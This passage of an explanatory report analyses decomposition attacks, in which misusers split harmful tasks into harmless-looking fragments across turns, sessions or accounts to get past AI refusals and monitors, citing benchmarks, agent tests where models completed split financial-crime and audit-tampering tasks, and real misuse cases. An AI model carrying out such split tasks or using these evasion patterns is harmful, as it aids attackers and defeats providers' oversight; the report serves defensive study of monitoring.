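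The attackers were also far from perfect at splitting questions. Some fragments left out context the other model needed to answer them, and at least one repeated the forbidden question. Some questions probably have no useful split, because the answer is an isolated fact that nothing else implies.

Data privacy has a similar history. Organisations thought they could publish records safely by removing names, until researchers showed that a combination of ordinary details could single out one person. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual, but makes the data less accurate for everybody. Glukhov and colleagues borrow much of their mathematics from that field, and their approach involves much the same tradeoff.

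### Request, set or use

The definition of decomposition does not specify whether the harm lies in a single request, in the set of requests, or in what somebody does with the answers. A provider would count something different in each case.

Suppose that a stagehand asks whether the prize box is large because she has to find a trolley for it, and a contestant sends the same words in order to cheat. The harm cannot lie in the request, because the requests are identical. The answer also leaks the same amount to both askers, moving each from 1/8 to 1/4. The provider must answer both or refuse both unless it knows something else about them. The same can be true of a biology student and a would-be attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* includes this difficulty in its tests by pairing 91 harmful tasks with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. A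 monitor scores worse if it blocks those harmless requests along with the attacks.

A fragment can also become harmful because of answers the asker already has. The hint about the shelf leaks 0.69 to a contestant who knows that the box is large and red, but 0.17 to someone who knows nothing. The harm still comes from the three answers together, because whichever comes last completes the set. If the contestant had asked about the shelf first and the colour last, the question about colour would have completed it.

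Strike counts don't handle this well. A strike for the request that completes the set would penalise whichever question happened to come last. The provider may not know that the set is complete, because the contestant could have learned the other two facts from a friend or another company's model.

The hardest case is a fan of the show who collects all three hints out of curiosity and never works out which box they point to. Researchers' definitions classify him differently. The main measure of attack success in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* counts a task as complete once one party has received every answer it requires, so the fan has succeeded. The paper also reports a stricter measure, which requires the assembled result to work. Liao and colleagues define risk as the probability that the combined output is forbidden, so there is nothing to measure if he never combines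 the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which deals with AI agents, places the harm even later, at the agent's first commitment to a harmful step, on the grounds that a user's message alone is never the harm.

Use seems the best choice morally, since the fan has hurt nobody. It is a poor choice for a provider, because people usually combine and use the answers where the provider cannot see them. A complete set of answers is often the last thing the provider could observe. Agents are a partial exception, because an agent that runs commands on the service does some of this where the provider can monitor it.

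A provider could reasonably base its rule on how severe the possible harm is. If the harm could be catastrophic, it might restrict anyone who has collected all the pieces of a task, accepting that some of them will only be curious. For lesser harms, it could wait for some sign that the person is using the pieces. We don't know how many curious people such a rule would restrict. The benchmark of 91 tasks can't be used to estimate this, because its design ensures that no harmless user ever collects all the pieces of a task.

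### How the risk depends on the model

The quiz assistant always knows where the prize is, but a real model may give wrong or vague answers that add up to nothing useful. Better models may therefore make decomposition more dangerous, though the theorem Liao and colleagues prove about this supports only a weaker conclusion.

They define composed risk as the probability that *k* answers, once somebody has combined them, produce a forbidden result. They compare this risk for two sources of answers. One is the model. The other is the reference distribution, the pattern of answers implicit in the training data, which an ideal learner with unlimited data would reproduce. The model's excess loss, Δ, is how much worse it predicts those answers than the ideal learner would. If Δ is the same for each fragment, then

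|*R*(model) − *R*(reference)| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

With five fragments and an excess loss of 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the composed risk of the reference distribution were 30%, the model's would lie between about 8% and 52%. Cutting the excess loss to 0.005 would narrow the range to between 19% and 41%.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
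2. The model answers each fragment independently, so the divergences add up to *k*Δ.
3. Combining the answers cannot increase the divergence, because processing data never makes two sources easier to tell apart.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts a divergence of *k*Δ into a difference of at most √(*k*Δ/2) in the probability of any outcome, including a forbidden one.

A lower excess loss ties the model's risk more closely to that of the reference distribution, so improving the model can raise or lower its risk. If the training data contain scattered ingredients for something harmful, a better model may become better at supplying them. Without such ingredients, the reference risk is close to zero, and improvement pushes the model's risk towards zero too. A poor model could also start above the reference risk and become safer as it improved. Liao and colleagues say that the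 theorem does not show that risk must rise with scale. They also have to assume separately that larger models have no higher excess loss on the permitted questions.

The bound may be too loose to be of much use for real models. It depends on the loss over whole answers, where small errors on each token add up. No two probabilities can differ by more than 1, so with five fragments the bound is trivially true once the excess loss reaches 0.4 per answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is an average of only 0.004 per token. It is hard to tell whether any current model is that close to its reference distribution, because nobody can measure the ideal learner's loss directly.

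Safety training deliberately moves a model away from its training data. When a model refuses a fragment that would be answered in that data, its excess loss is higher, and under the theorem its composed risk can then be far below the reference risk. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that refusals are useless.

Liao and colleagues also tested the underlying mechanism with harmless material. They took 100 sets of instructions from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and broke each into supporting facts. They then trained small models of five widths on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. The wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability, so they were better at recovering instructions from scattered facts. Their advantage over narrower models was also larger on these instructions than on a comparison set of 100 others. But according to the paper's main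 text, the training data contained supporting facts for both sets, so it is unclear what that gap measures.

The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, at least for very small models and ordinary instructions. The theorem cannot show whether larger commercial models give a misuser more useful fragments. That requires a direct comparison, which Liao and colleagues also attempted.

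## How much splitting a task helps a misuser

Uplift is how much better a misuser does with a model's help than with what was available anyway, so it is also the most that a ban can take away from them. An attack's success rate, the share of harmful tasks that a simulated attacker completes, is the simplest score but a poor guide to danger, because the attacker might have completed the same tasks with a search engine or a free model that never refuses.

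Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define uplift on a set of tasks *T* as a subtraction:

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and *r*(weak) is the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes when asked directly. Suppose the weak model answers 80 of 100 harmful questions, and an attacker who also uses the strong model answers 85. The attacker's success rate is 85%, but the uplift is only 5 points. If the weak model answers 25 of 100 harder questions and the attacker answers 50, the success rate is only 50%, but the uplift is 25 points.

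This pairing of a weak model with a strong one comes from Jones and colleagues. Their simulated attacker succeeded in 43% of its attempts to write code with deliberate security holes when it combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, compared with about 3% or less using either model alone.

### Why easy questions cannot show uplift

A test question can't measure uplift if it is so easy that the weak model already answers it. Brown and colleagues found this problem in the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. After a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80%.

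An attacker also has no reason to split a question that the strong model will answer whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Splitting lowered accuracy on this test, where there were almost no refusals to get past. This suggests that when splitting does help, the benefit comes from getting past refusals and not from the extra work the models do on each question.

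A suitable question must therefore be one that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. Very few questions meet all three conditions.

### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues built a system called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to find such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates by making existing test questions harder and more harmful. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which several strong, compliant models agreed about the answer, and of those, the 1,227 that a safety-trained Claude model refused. They then removed any that weak models didn't get wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology. According to the paper's appendix, there were 7,500 candidates over three rounds, so about 1% or a little less survived.

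The simulated attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. It could send a strong model up to twelve requests per question and had to work out the final answer itself. The researchers also tried four kinds of jailbreak with the same limit, and an improved version of the decomposition attack. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
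|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Decomposition did much better than jailbreaks on GPT-5 and moderately better on o3. The two did about equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which both answered most of the questions when asked directly. The comparison slightly favors jailbreaks because it uses the best of four for each model, but the pattern makes sense. A misuser has little need to split a task if a cruder method works, so decomposition should matter more as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

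Most of GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% is not uplift. The direct score is far below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If each question has four options, as the published examples do, a misuser whom GPT-5 refused could score 25% by guessing. The small model scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered the fragments without a strong model. GPT-5's help added roughly 12 to 21 points to that baseline.

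Another way to allow for guessing is to assume the attacker knew some answers and picked at random on the rest. A score of 50.6% then corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers, and 45.3% to about 27%. That is still a real gain on questions chosen because GPT-5's competitors refuse them and small models fail them.

Several features of the test make the exact figures uncertain:

- With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily move a score by several points.
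- No biologist set the answer key. An answer counted as correct if the strong models had agreed on it.
- The filter kept questions that Claude refused, so Claude's low direct scores follow partly from the selection. GPT-5 took no part in the filtering, which makes its 1.3% better evidence that guarded models decline these questions.
- Newer models have since replaced all seven in the table.

The multiple-choice format is probably the largest limitation. Recognising the right answer among four options is much easier than producing it without them, as a misuser in a laboratory would have to.

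Brown and colleagues also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. The uplift was smaller on these, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

### How often GPT-5 refused the fragments

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the fragments and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so more than half of the attacker's supposedly innocent requests failed. That failure rate is much worse for the misuser than the flag rates of a few per cent that earlier tests found with a separate classifier.

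If a provider had counted each of GPT-5's failures to answer as a strike against the account, a misuser who sent twelve fragments would have collected about six strikes. Assuming refusals fell at random, the chance of collecting at least three strikes would have been about 99%. Brown and colleagues do not report how many harmless questions of similar difficulty GPT-5 refused, so it is unknown how many honest biologists such a rule would catch.

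The high refusal rate may be due as much to the attacker as to GPT-5. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the fragments, and a knowledgeable person would probably write better ones. The improved attack raised the score on o3 by 17 points without any change to o3.

### When the misuser already has a good model

Uplift depends on the baseline, and Qwen2.5-7B provides a low one. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger models whose weights are free to download. They tuned the attack less for these models, so more tuning might raise its scores somewhat. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

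| Downloadable model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

GPT-5 added nothing for a misuser who had Qwen3-235B, though a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score. GPT-5 helped misusers with Llama or Kimi more, but both models refused some of the questions when asked directly, and a misuser could retrain them not to refuse.

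Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% without outside help, while the small model scored at most 51% with help from GPT-5. On this test, a misuser who could run the larger model would have gained more from downloading it than from splitting questions for GPT-5.

The baseline has also kept rising. Brown and colleagues assumed that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by at least six months. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap is four months. A shorter gap means less time in which a guarded service can offer a misuser something they couldn't get elsewhere.

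Brown and colleagues point out that a service could provide uplift even if the misuser had an identical model at home. The service's hardware might run the model a hundred times faster, or the provider might have connected it to search tools and private data. This seems right for long tasks with a lot of trial and error. They could not have detected this uplift with their own questions, since speed does not affect a multiple-choice score.

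### Six hundred harmful aims

Liao and colleagues compared eight models to see whether larger ones give a misuser more useful answers. They collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of twelve areas ranging from bioterrorism to cheating in exams. A model whose refusals had been removed turned each aim into five questions and later combined the answers. Only the model that answered the questions changed. Four AI judges then compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one in each pair that would help more with the aim.

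Within both model families tested, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, the judges usually preferred the larger models' results to those of the smallest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also did well. Size mattered less between families. DeepSeek's chat model did worse than its general ability would suggest, apparently because it refused more of the questions.

Another AI judge classified each of the 24,000 answers to fragments as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an ordinary answer. Partial refusals gave some relevant information but included a warning or declined part of the request.

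| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| All eight models | 3.2% | 7.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.2 showed some reluctance on about a fifth of the fragments, more than any other model, but it rarely refused one completely. If full refusals were spread randomly across the fragments, only about 9% of the aims would have lost even one of their five answers, compared with 44% for DeepSeek. Liao and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a risk and still supply pieces that are useful once combined. This is partly true by the definition of a partial refusal, and they did not test how much worse the results would have been without those answers. But GPT-5.2 also received the highest average when judges scored each result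 separately, so its caution can't have hindered the attacker much by that measure.

A partial refusal shows that the model detected a possible problem, which could be useful evidence about an account. But counting each one as a strike would have the same drawback as counting full refusals, because harmless users receive them too.

Liao and colleagues found far lower refusal rates than Brown and colleagues did. Brown and colleagues used only biology questions that the filter had selected for being refused, while Liao and colleagues included many milder aims. The models and the fragments also differed. The refusal rate for fragments evidently varies a great deal with the task, so no single rate describes decomposition in general.

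The judges are the weakest part of this study. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 81% of the aims, but all four agreed for only 21%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.066 for that pair and between about 0.2 and 0.4 for most others. Kappa can be low when one side wins nearly every time, so it understates agreement in some of the lopsided comparisons, but the low values are still a reason for caution about which strong model is worse.

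The separate scores don't measure whether a text was correct, because the judges rated how convincing and specific it was. No human expert checked the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98 and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, averaged 0.85. Taken at face value, these scores would imply that a tiny free model gives a misuser most of the help that GPT-5.2 does.

Liao and colleagues did not compare splitting a task with asking for it directly, or with what the combining model could have written unaided. Their experiment therefore ranks models by how much they help within one procedure, but does not measure uplift in Brown and colleagues' sense.

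### Agents that carry out the task

When a model acts on a computer, researchers can inspect what it changed, so judging text matters less. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven agents on DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each agent received every task whole and then split into fragments, about six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after each fragment but kept the agent's changes to the workplace.

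An attack counted as successful only if the workplace ended up meeting every condition for that task. In the refusal figures, a split task counted as refused if the agent refused at least one fragment.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Succeeded, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
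| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

Even the most cautious agent refused nothing in 83% of the split tasks, whether it completed them or failed, so a strike count based on refusals would have stayed at zero in those tasks. Separate classifiers would have added few strikes. Three openly available ones labelled about 97% of the 1,522 fragments harmless when shown each fragment alone. At a flag rate of 3%, a six-fragment task has about a 0.05% chance of producing three strikes.

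Most of the failures on split tasks were mistakes, such as a malformed command or a wrong value carried forward from an earlier step. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did worse than smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Both also refused more often. A misuser who kept retrying would presumably get past some of the mistakes, so these success rates may understate what they could do.

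To check that the tasks were hard, the researchers gave them whole to a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It refused none of the tasks and completed none. A weak unguarded model is therefore not enough, but GLM-5.3, whose weights are also free to download, is a stronger comparison. It completed 53% of the split tasks, more than GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Opus 5, and the best closed agents beat it by only 15 percentage points. The study therefore gives strong evidence that splitting defeats refusals, but much weaker evidence that guarded services give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

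Kothamasu and colleagues also designed every task to be divisible, so their results don't show what share of real harmful tasks can be split. Their comparison with MT-AgentRisk, an earlier collection of 365 tasks adapted from other tests, suggests that this design matters a lot. Splitting the MT-AgentRisk tasks produced smaller gains, raising GPT-5-mini's success rate from 33% to 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 45%, partly because the agents refused far fewer of those tasks when they received them whole.

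### From answers to harm

In all of these experiments, another model or a simulated workplace stands in for the misuser's own work. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. Trials with people give some idea of how imperfect the substitute is, at least in biology.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a misuser might not have needed to split problems like these into smaller tasks. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use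 of the models.

Laboratory work is harder still. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pooled estimate across tasks was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of a quarter to a 2.6-fold improvement.

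The companies' safety classifiers were switched off in that trial. Splitting a task can at best recover what a model that didn't refuse would have said directly, so the result suggests that splitting would not have turned many such novices into competent virologists in mid-2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about people with training, who may need only one missing piece.

The result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations in November 2026 and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that newer models were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back as much as poor manual skill did, a repeat of the trial could turn out differently. Neither trial compared people who split their requests with people who asked openly, so the uplift a human misuser gets from splitting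 a task is still unmeasured.

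## What documented misuse cases show

Most of the attackers in those experiments were computer models. AI providers and security companies have reported on real people who spread harmful work over many requests, conversations or accounts. The reports are uneven, but most give some idea of how far an operation had progressed before anyone stopped it, and what effect a ban had.

### Work split into ordinary-looking tasks

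In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group ran Claude Code inside its own software, which divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results across sessions. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests.

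Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't name the system that detected the attack, or say that detection relied on combining evidence across sessions. The volume was certainly unusual. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the operation made several requests per second at its peak. Splitting a task multiplies the number of requests, so a provider can sometimes notice the volume even when every request looks fine. Volume would be a much weaker signal if an attacker needed only 40 answers.

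By the time of the alarm, the group had already entered some of its targets' networks. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. There is evidence that the group had passed its access to those networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account would not revoke that access.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 40 operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These five spread their misuse in different ways.

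| Operation | Spread over | Detected through | Progress by then | After the bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing aimed at Iranians | Small sessions, and accounts in 16 organisations | Not stated | Tools built and tested | Anthropic shared its findings with partners |
| Missile guidance software in Yemen | Many sessions | Internal investigation | One rocket test-fired, apparently without success | The group still had offline simulation tools |
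| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Ordinary business requests | Breaches of usage and location rules | Supplier and tender documents written | Anthropic watches for new accounts |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts | Internal investigation | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Anthropic expects the operator to try again |
| Copying of Claude's reasoning by Alibaba | Two pools of accounts, nearly 5,000 in the first | Account data and irregular activity | Over 151 million exchanges in three months | Traffic moved to the second pool |

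The Iranian case allows a rough comparison of direct and split requests. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user split the work across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, so we don't know how large the difference was. Its direction matches what Kothamasu and colleagues measured in their simulated workplace.

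The user apparently asked openly before splitting the work, so some of the best evidence of intent came early. A monitor that assessed each session alone would have lost that evidence, but a record attached to the user could have kept it if refusals counted towards the record and Anthropic had connected the accounts.

In the Yemeni case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group still got far enough to test-fire a rocket. It returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic doesn't say how long it had been blocking requests before it banned the accounts.

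The Russian buyer asked for things like price enquiries and supplier searches, and Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to catch because each request seems mundane. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw the whole account could have learned its purpose from one of those briefings, without inferring it from the purchases. The buyer had also hidden their location. Anthropic doesn't serve Russia, so it had grounds for a ban without judging the requests. It used the same rule to ban two researchers working on toxins, whose requests its biology classifier had mostly let through by design.

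*Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, draws on prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' own machines. Some attackers split risky work over several sessions and files, which was often effective. Many did something simpler, such as claiming to own the system they were attacking.

The most developed example of splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles. In campaigns over several months, its operators compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. In another case, a model started to resist someone building a tool to knock websites offline, but only after supplying a basic version. These logs can't show whether a provider silently flagged an account or banned it after the log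 ended.

### One operator, many accounts

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. A strike count for any of these accounts would have started at zero and covered a single conversation.

OpenAI still caught the developer through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but it doesn't explain how it connected the accounts. It seems to have found the operation early, although some copies of the malware were probably already in circulation. Banning the accounts can't have hindered the developer much, since the accounts were disposable. OpenAI also got a code-hosting company to take down the page distributing the malware, which probably mattered more.

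Other operators spread their work less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Korean-language group whose accounts each seemed to serve one technical purpose, and a Russian-speaking operator who used a few accounts and returned to the same code in several conversations. ChatGPT refused this operator's openly malicious requests but supplied building blocks that were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI says it handles such "gray zone" requests by looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. It found no evidence that either operation had gained abilities beyond what was publicly available. If that is right, the operators mostly gained speed and convenience, which OpenAI did not measure.

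Misuse is sometimes spread across accounts simply because several people are doing the work. OpenAI reported a scheme involving fraudulent job applications in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Four months later, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) described operations resembling schemes that others have attributed to North Korea. In these operations, core operators generated résumés in bulk for invented people, while apparent contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications.

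Chatbots routinely help with résumés, so a monitor would have had to notice the number of invented people or the contact between operators and contractors. OpenAI doesn't say how it detected the accounts. It banned them and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, but it could not tell whether the applications had succeeded.

The documented cases with the most accounts involve unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. These requests are not fragments of a harmful task in the sense used so far, but they show how little each account may reveal. At its peak, the Alibaba operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic, or about 850 per account, which might well stand out. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to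 Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent five or six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might.

Several unrelated people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. A strike count for that account would have combined the behaviour of all these customers. Anthropic identified the reseller partly because its operators logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

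When someone misuses a stolen API key, the strikes count against the key's owner. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the malicious traffic with the customers' own. If Anthropic had only counted strikes by account, it would have penalised those customers.

### Returning after a ban

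On 10 February 2026 a woman killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June, but she evaded the ban with a second account, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported. Automated systems had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

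O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the attacker's first account, and OpenAI closed it after a human reviewed it. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

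In this case, the classifier raised a flag and the reviewer confirmed it about eight months before the attack. The ban failed because it applied to the account, not the person. Linking the two accounts would have let OpenAI close the second one, but it is unclear whether that would have prevented the killings.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the police may have mattered more. The company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. She also promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically review its thresholds for detecting potential violence.

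In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Because the work was to take place at a military institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The investigation began with one serious flag, so a rule that waited for a third strike might have missed the network.

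Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. After that, Anthropic would have seen fewer flags from these users even if their questions had not changed.

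In response to the distillation campaigns, Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require some users to verify their identity.

Providers sometimes help each other find people who have changed services. A tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to its service led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. OpenAI used Anthropic's published findings to connect an influence operation on Claude to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Neither company could have made these connections from its own records alone.

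### The Las Vegas bombing

On 1 January 2025 a man shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck and blew it up outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Several bystanders had minor injuries. Police said the following week that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, asking factual questions about explosives and firearms, among other things. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

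This is a hard case for any kind of counting, because hunters, novelists and people who have just watched a film ask questions like these too. Attackers are so rare among them that even a monitor with a low false-positive rate would flag far more harmless people than attackers. A real monitor might not achieve a low rate, because the attacker's text may be no different from anyone else's.

Reading all his questions together would help only if curious people asked that combination much less often than the individual questions. They may ask it somewhat less often, but nobody outside OpenAI can check by how much. The warnings suggest only that ChatGPT recognised a sensitive subject, since it would presumably have warned a novelist as well.

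The Tumbler Ridge account was easier to flag because its text, according to the plaintiffs, was about violence and planning. When users don't state their intent, a provider can judge only by the topics they raise. Even a correct flag in Las Vegas might have changed little, since the attacker could have looked up the same facts elsewhere.

### What case reports leave out

Providers can report only the misuse they find, and they choose which of it to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. The roughly 40 operations in its September report are a tiny part of its enforcement, which involves thousands of bans a day. The cases show that people spread misuse over sessions and accounts, but not how often this happens or what share of it providers miss.

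Documented cases probably underrepresent the best-hidden operations most. If Anthropic had linked only five of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts, it would have reported a five-account operation. There may also have been a thirtieth account that it never found. A developer like the one behind ScopeCreep would not appear as a case if nobody connected the accounts.

Talos's logs came from hackers who had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Providers did not select the logs, but careful attackers are probably underrepresented in them. By matching the logs against their own records, providers could estimate their recall, meaning the share of these attackers they had already banned, though only for careless attackers.

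The Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge cases became public because of what the users did afterwards. People who asked similar questions and harmed nobody do not appear in police statements or lawsuits, so the two cases can't show how well any pattern of questions predicts violence.

Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to a survey. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. The search also picked up harmless work because it started from a group of users rather than a suspicious request. But it could cover only activity Anthropic had already connected to those institutions.

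These reports also leave out wrongful bans. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones. It found that eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work, but believed that they all belonged to the same team. Readers can't tell how often the same methods link an innocent stranger to an operation, so they can't calculate the precision of the bans.

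## Counting within one conversation

A conversation is the smallest unit in which a provider can weigh several requests together, and usually the easiest. The model uses the earlier messages to write its next reply, so a monitor can read the same text without storing anything extra or knowing who the user is.

A strike count marks each turn (one request and its reply) as flagged or not, then adds up the flags. A monitor can instead add up the scores that determine the flags, including scores too low to trigger one. Or it can read the conversation so far and judge it as a whole.

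### When every turn passes and the conversation fails

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the problem "Conversational Risk Accumulation" and define it with two scores. The first, *g*(*t*ᵢ), rates turn *i* on its own, from 0 to 1. The second, *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), rates the same turn in light of all the earlier ones. A conversation shows accumulated risk if three things are true:

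1. The conversation as a whole breaks the rules.
2. Every turn looks acceptable alone: max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ, where τ is the turn threshold.
3. For some scoring function *G*, the history gives the risk away: max *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, where θ is the conversation threshold.

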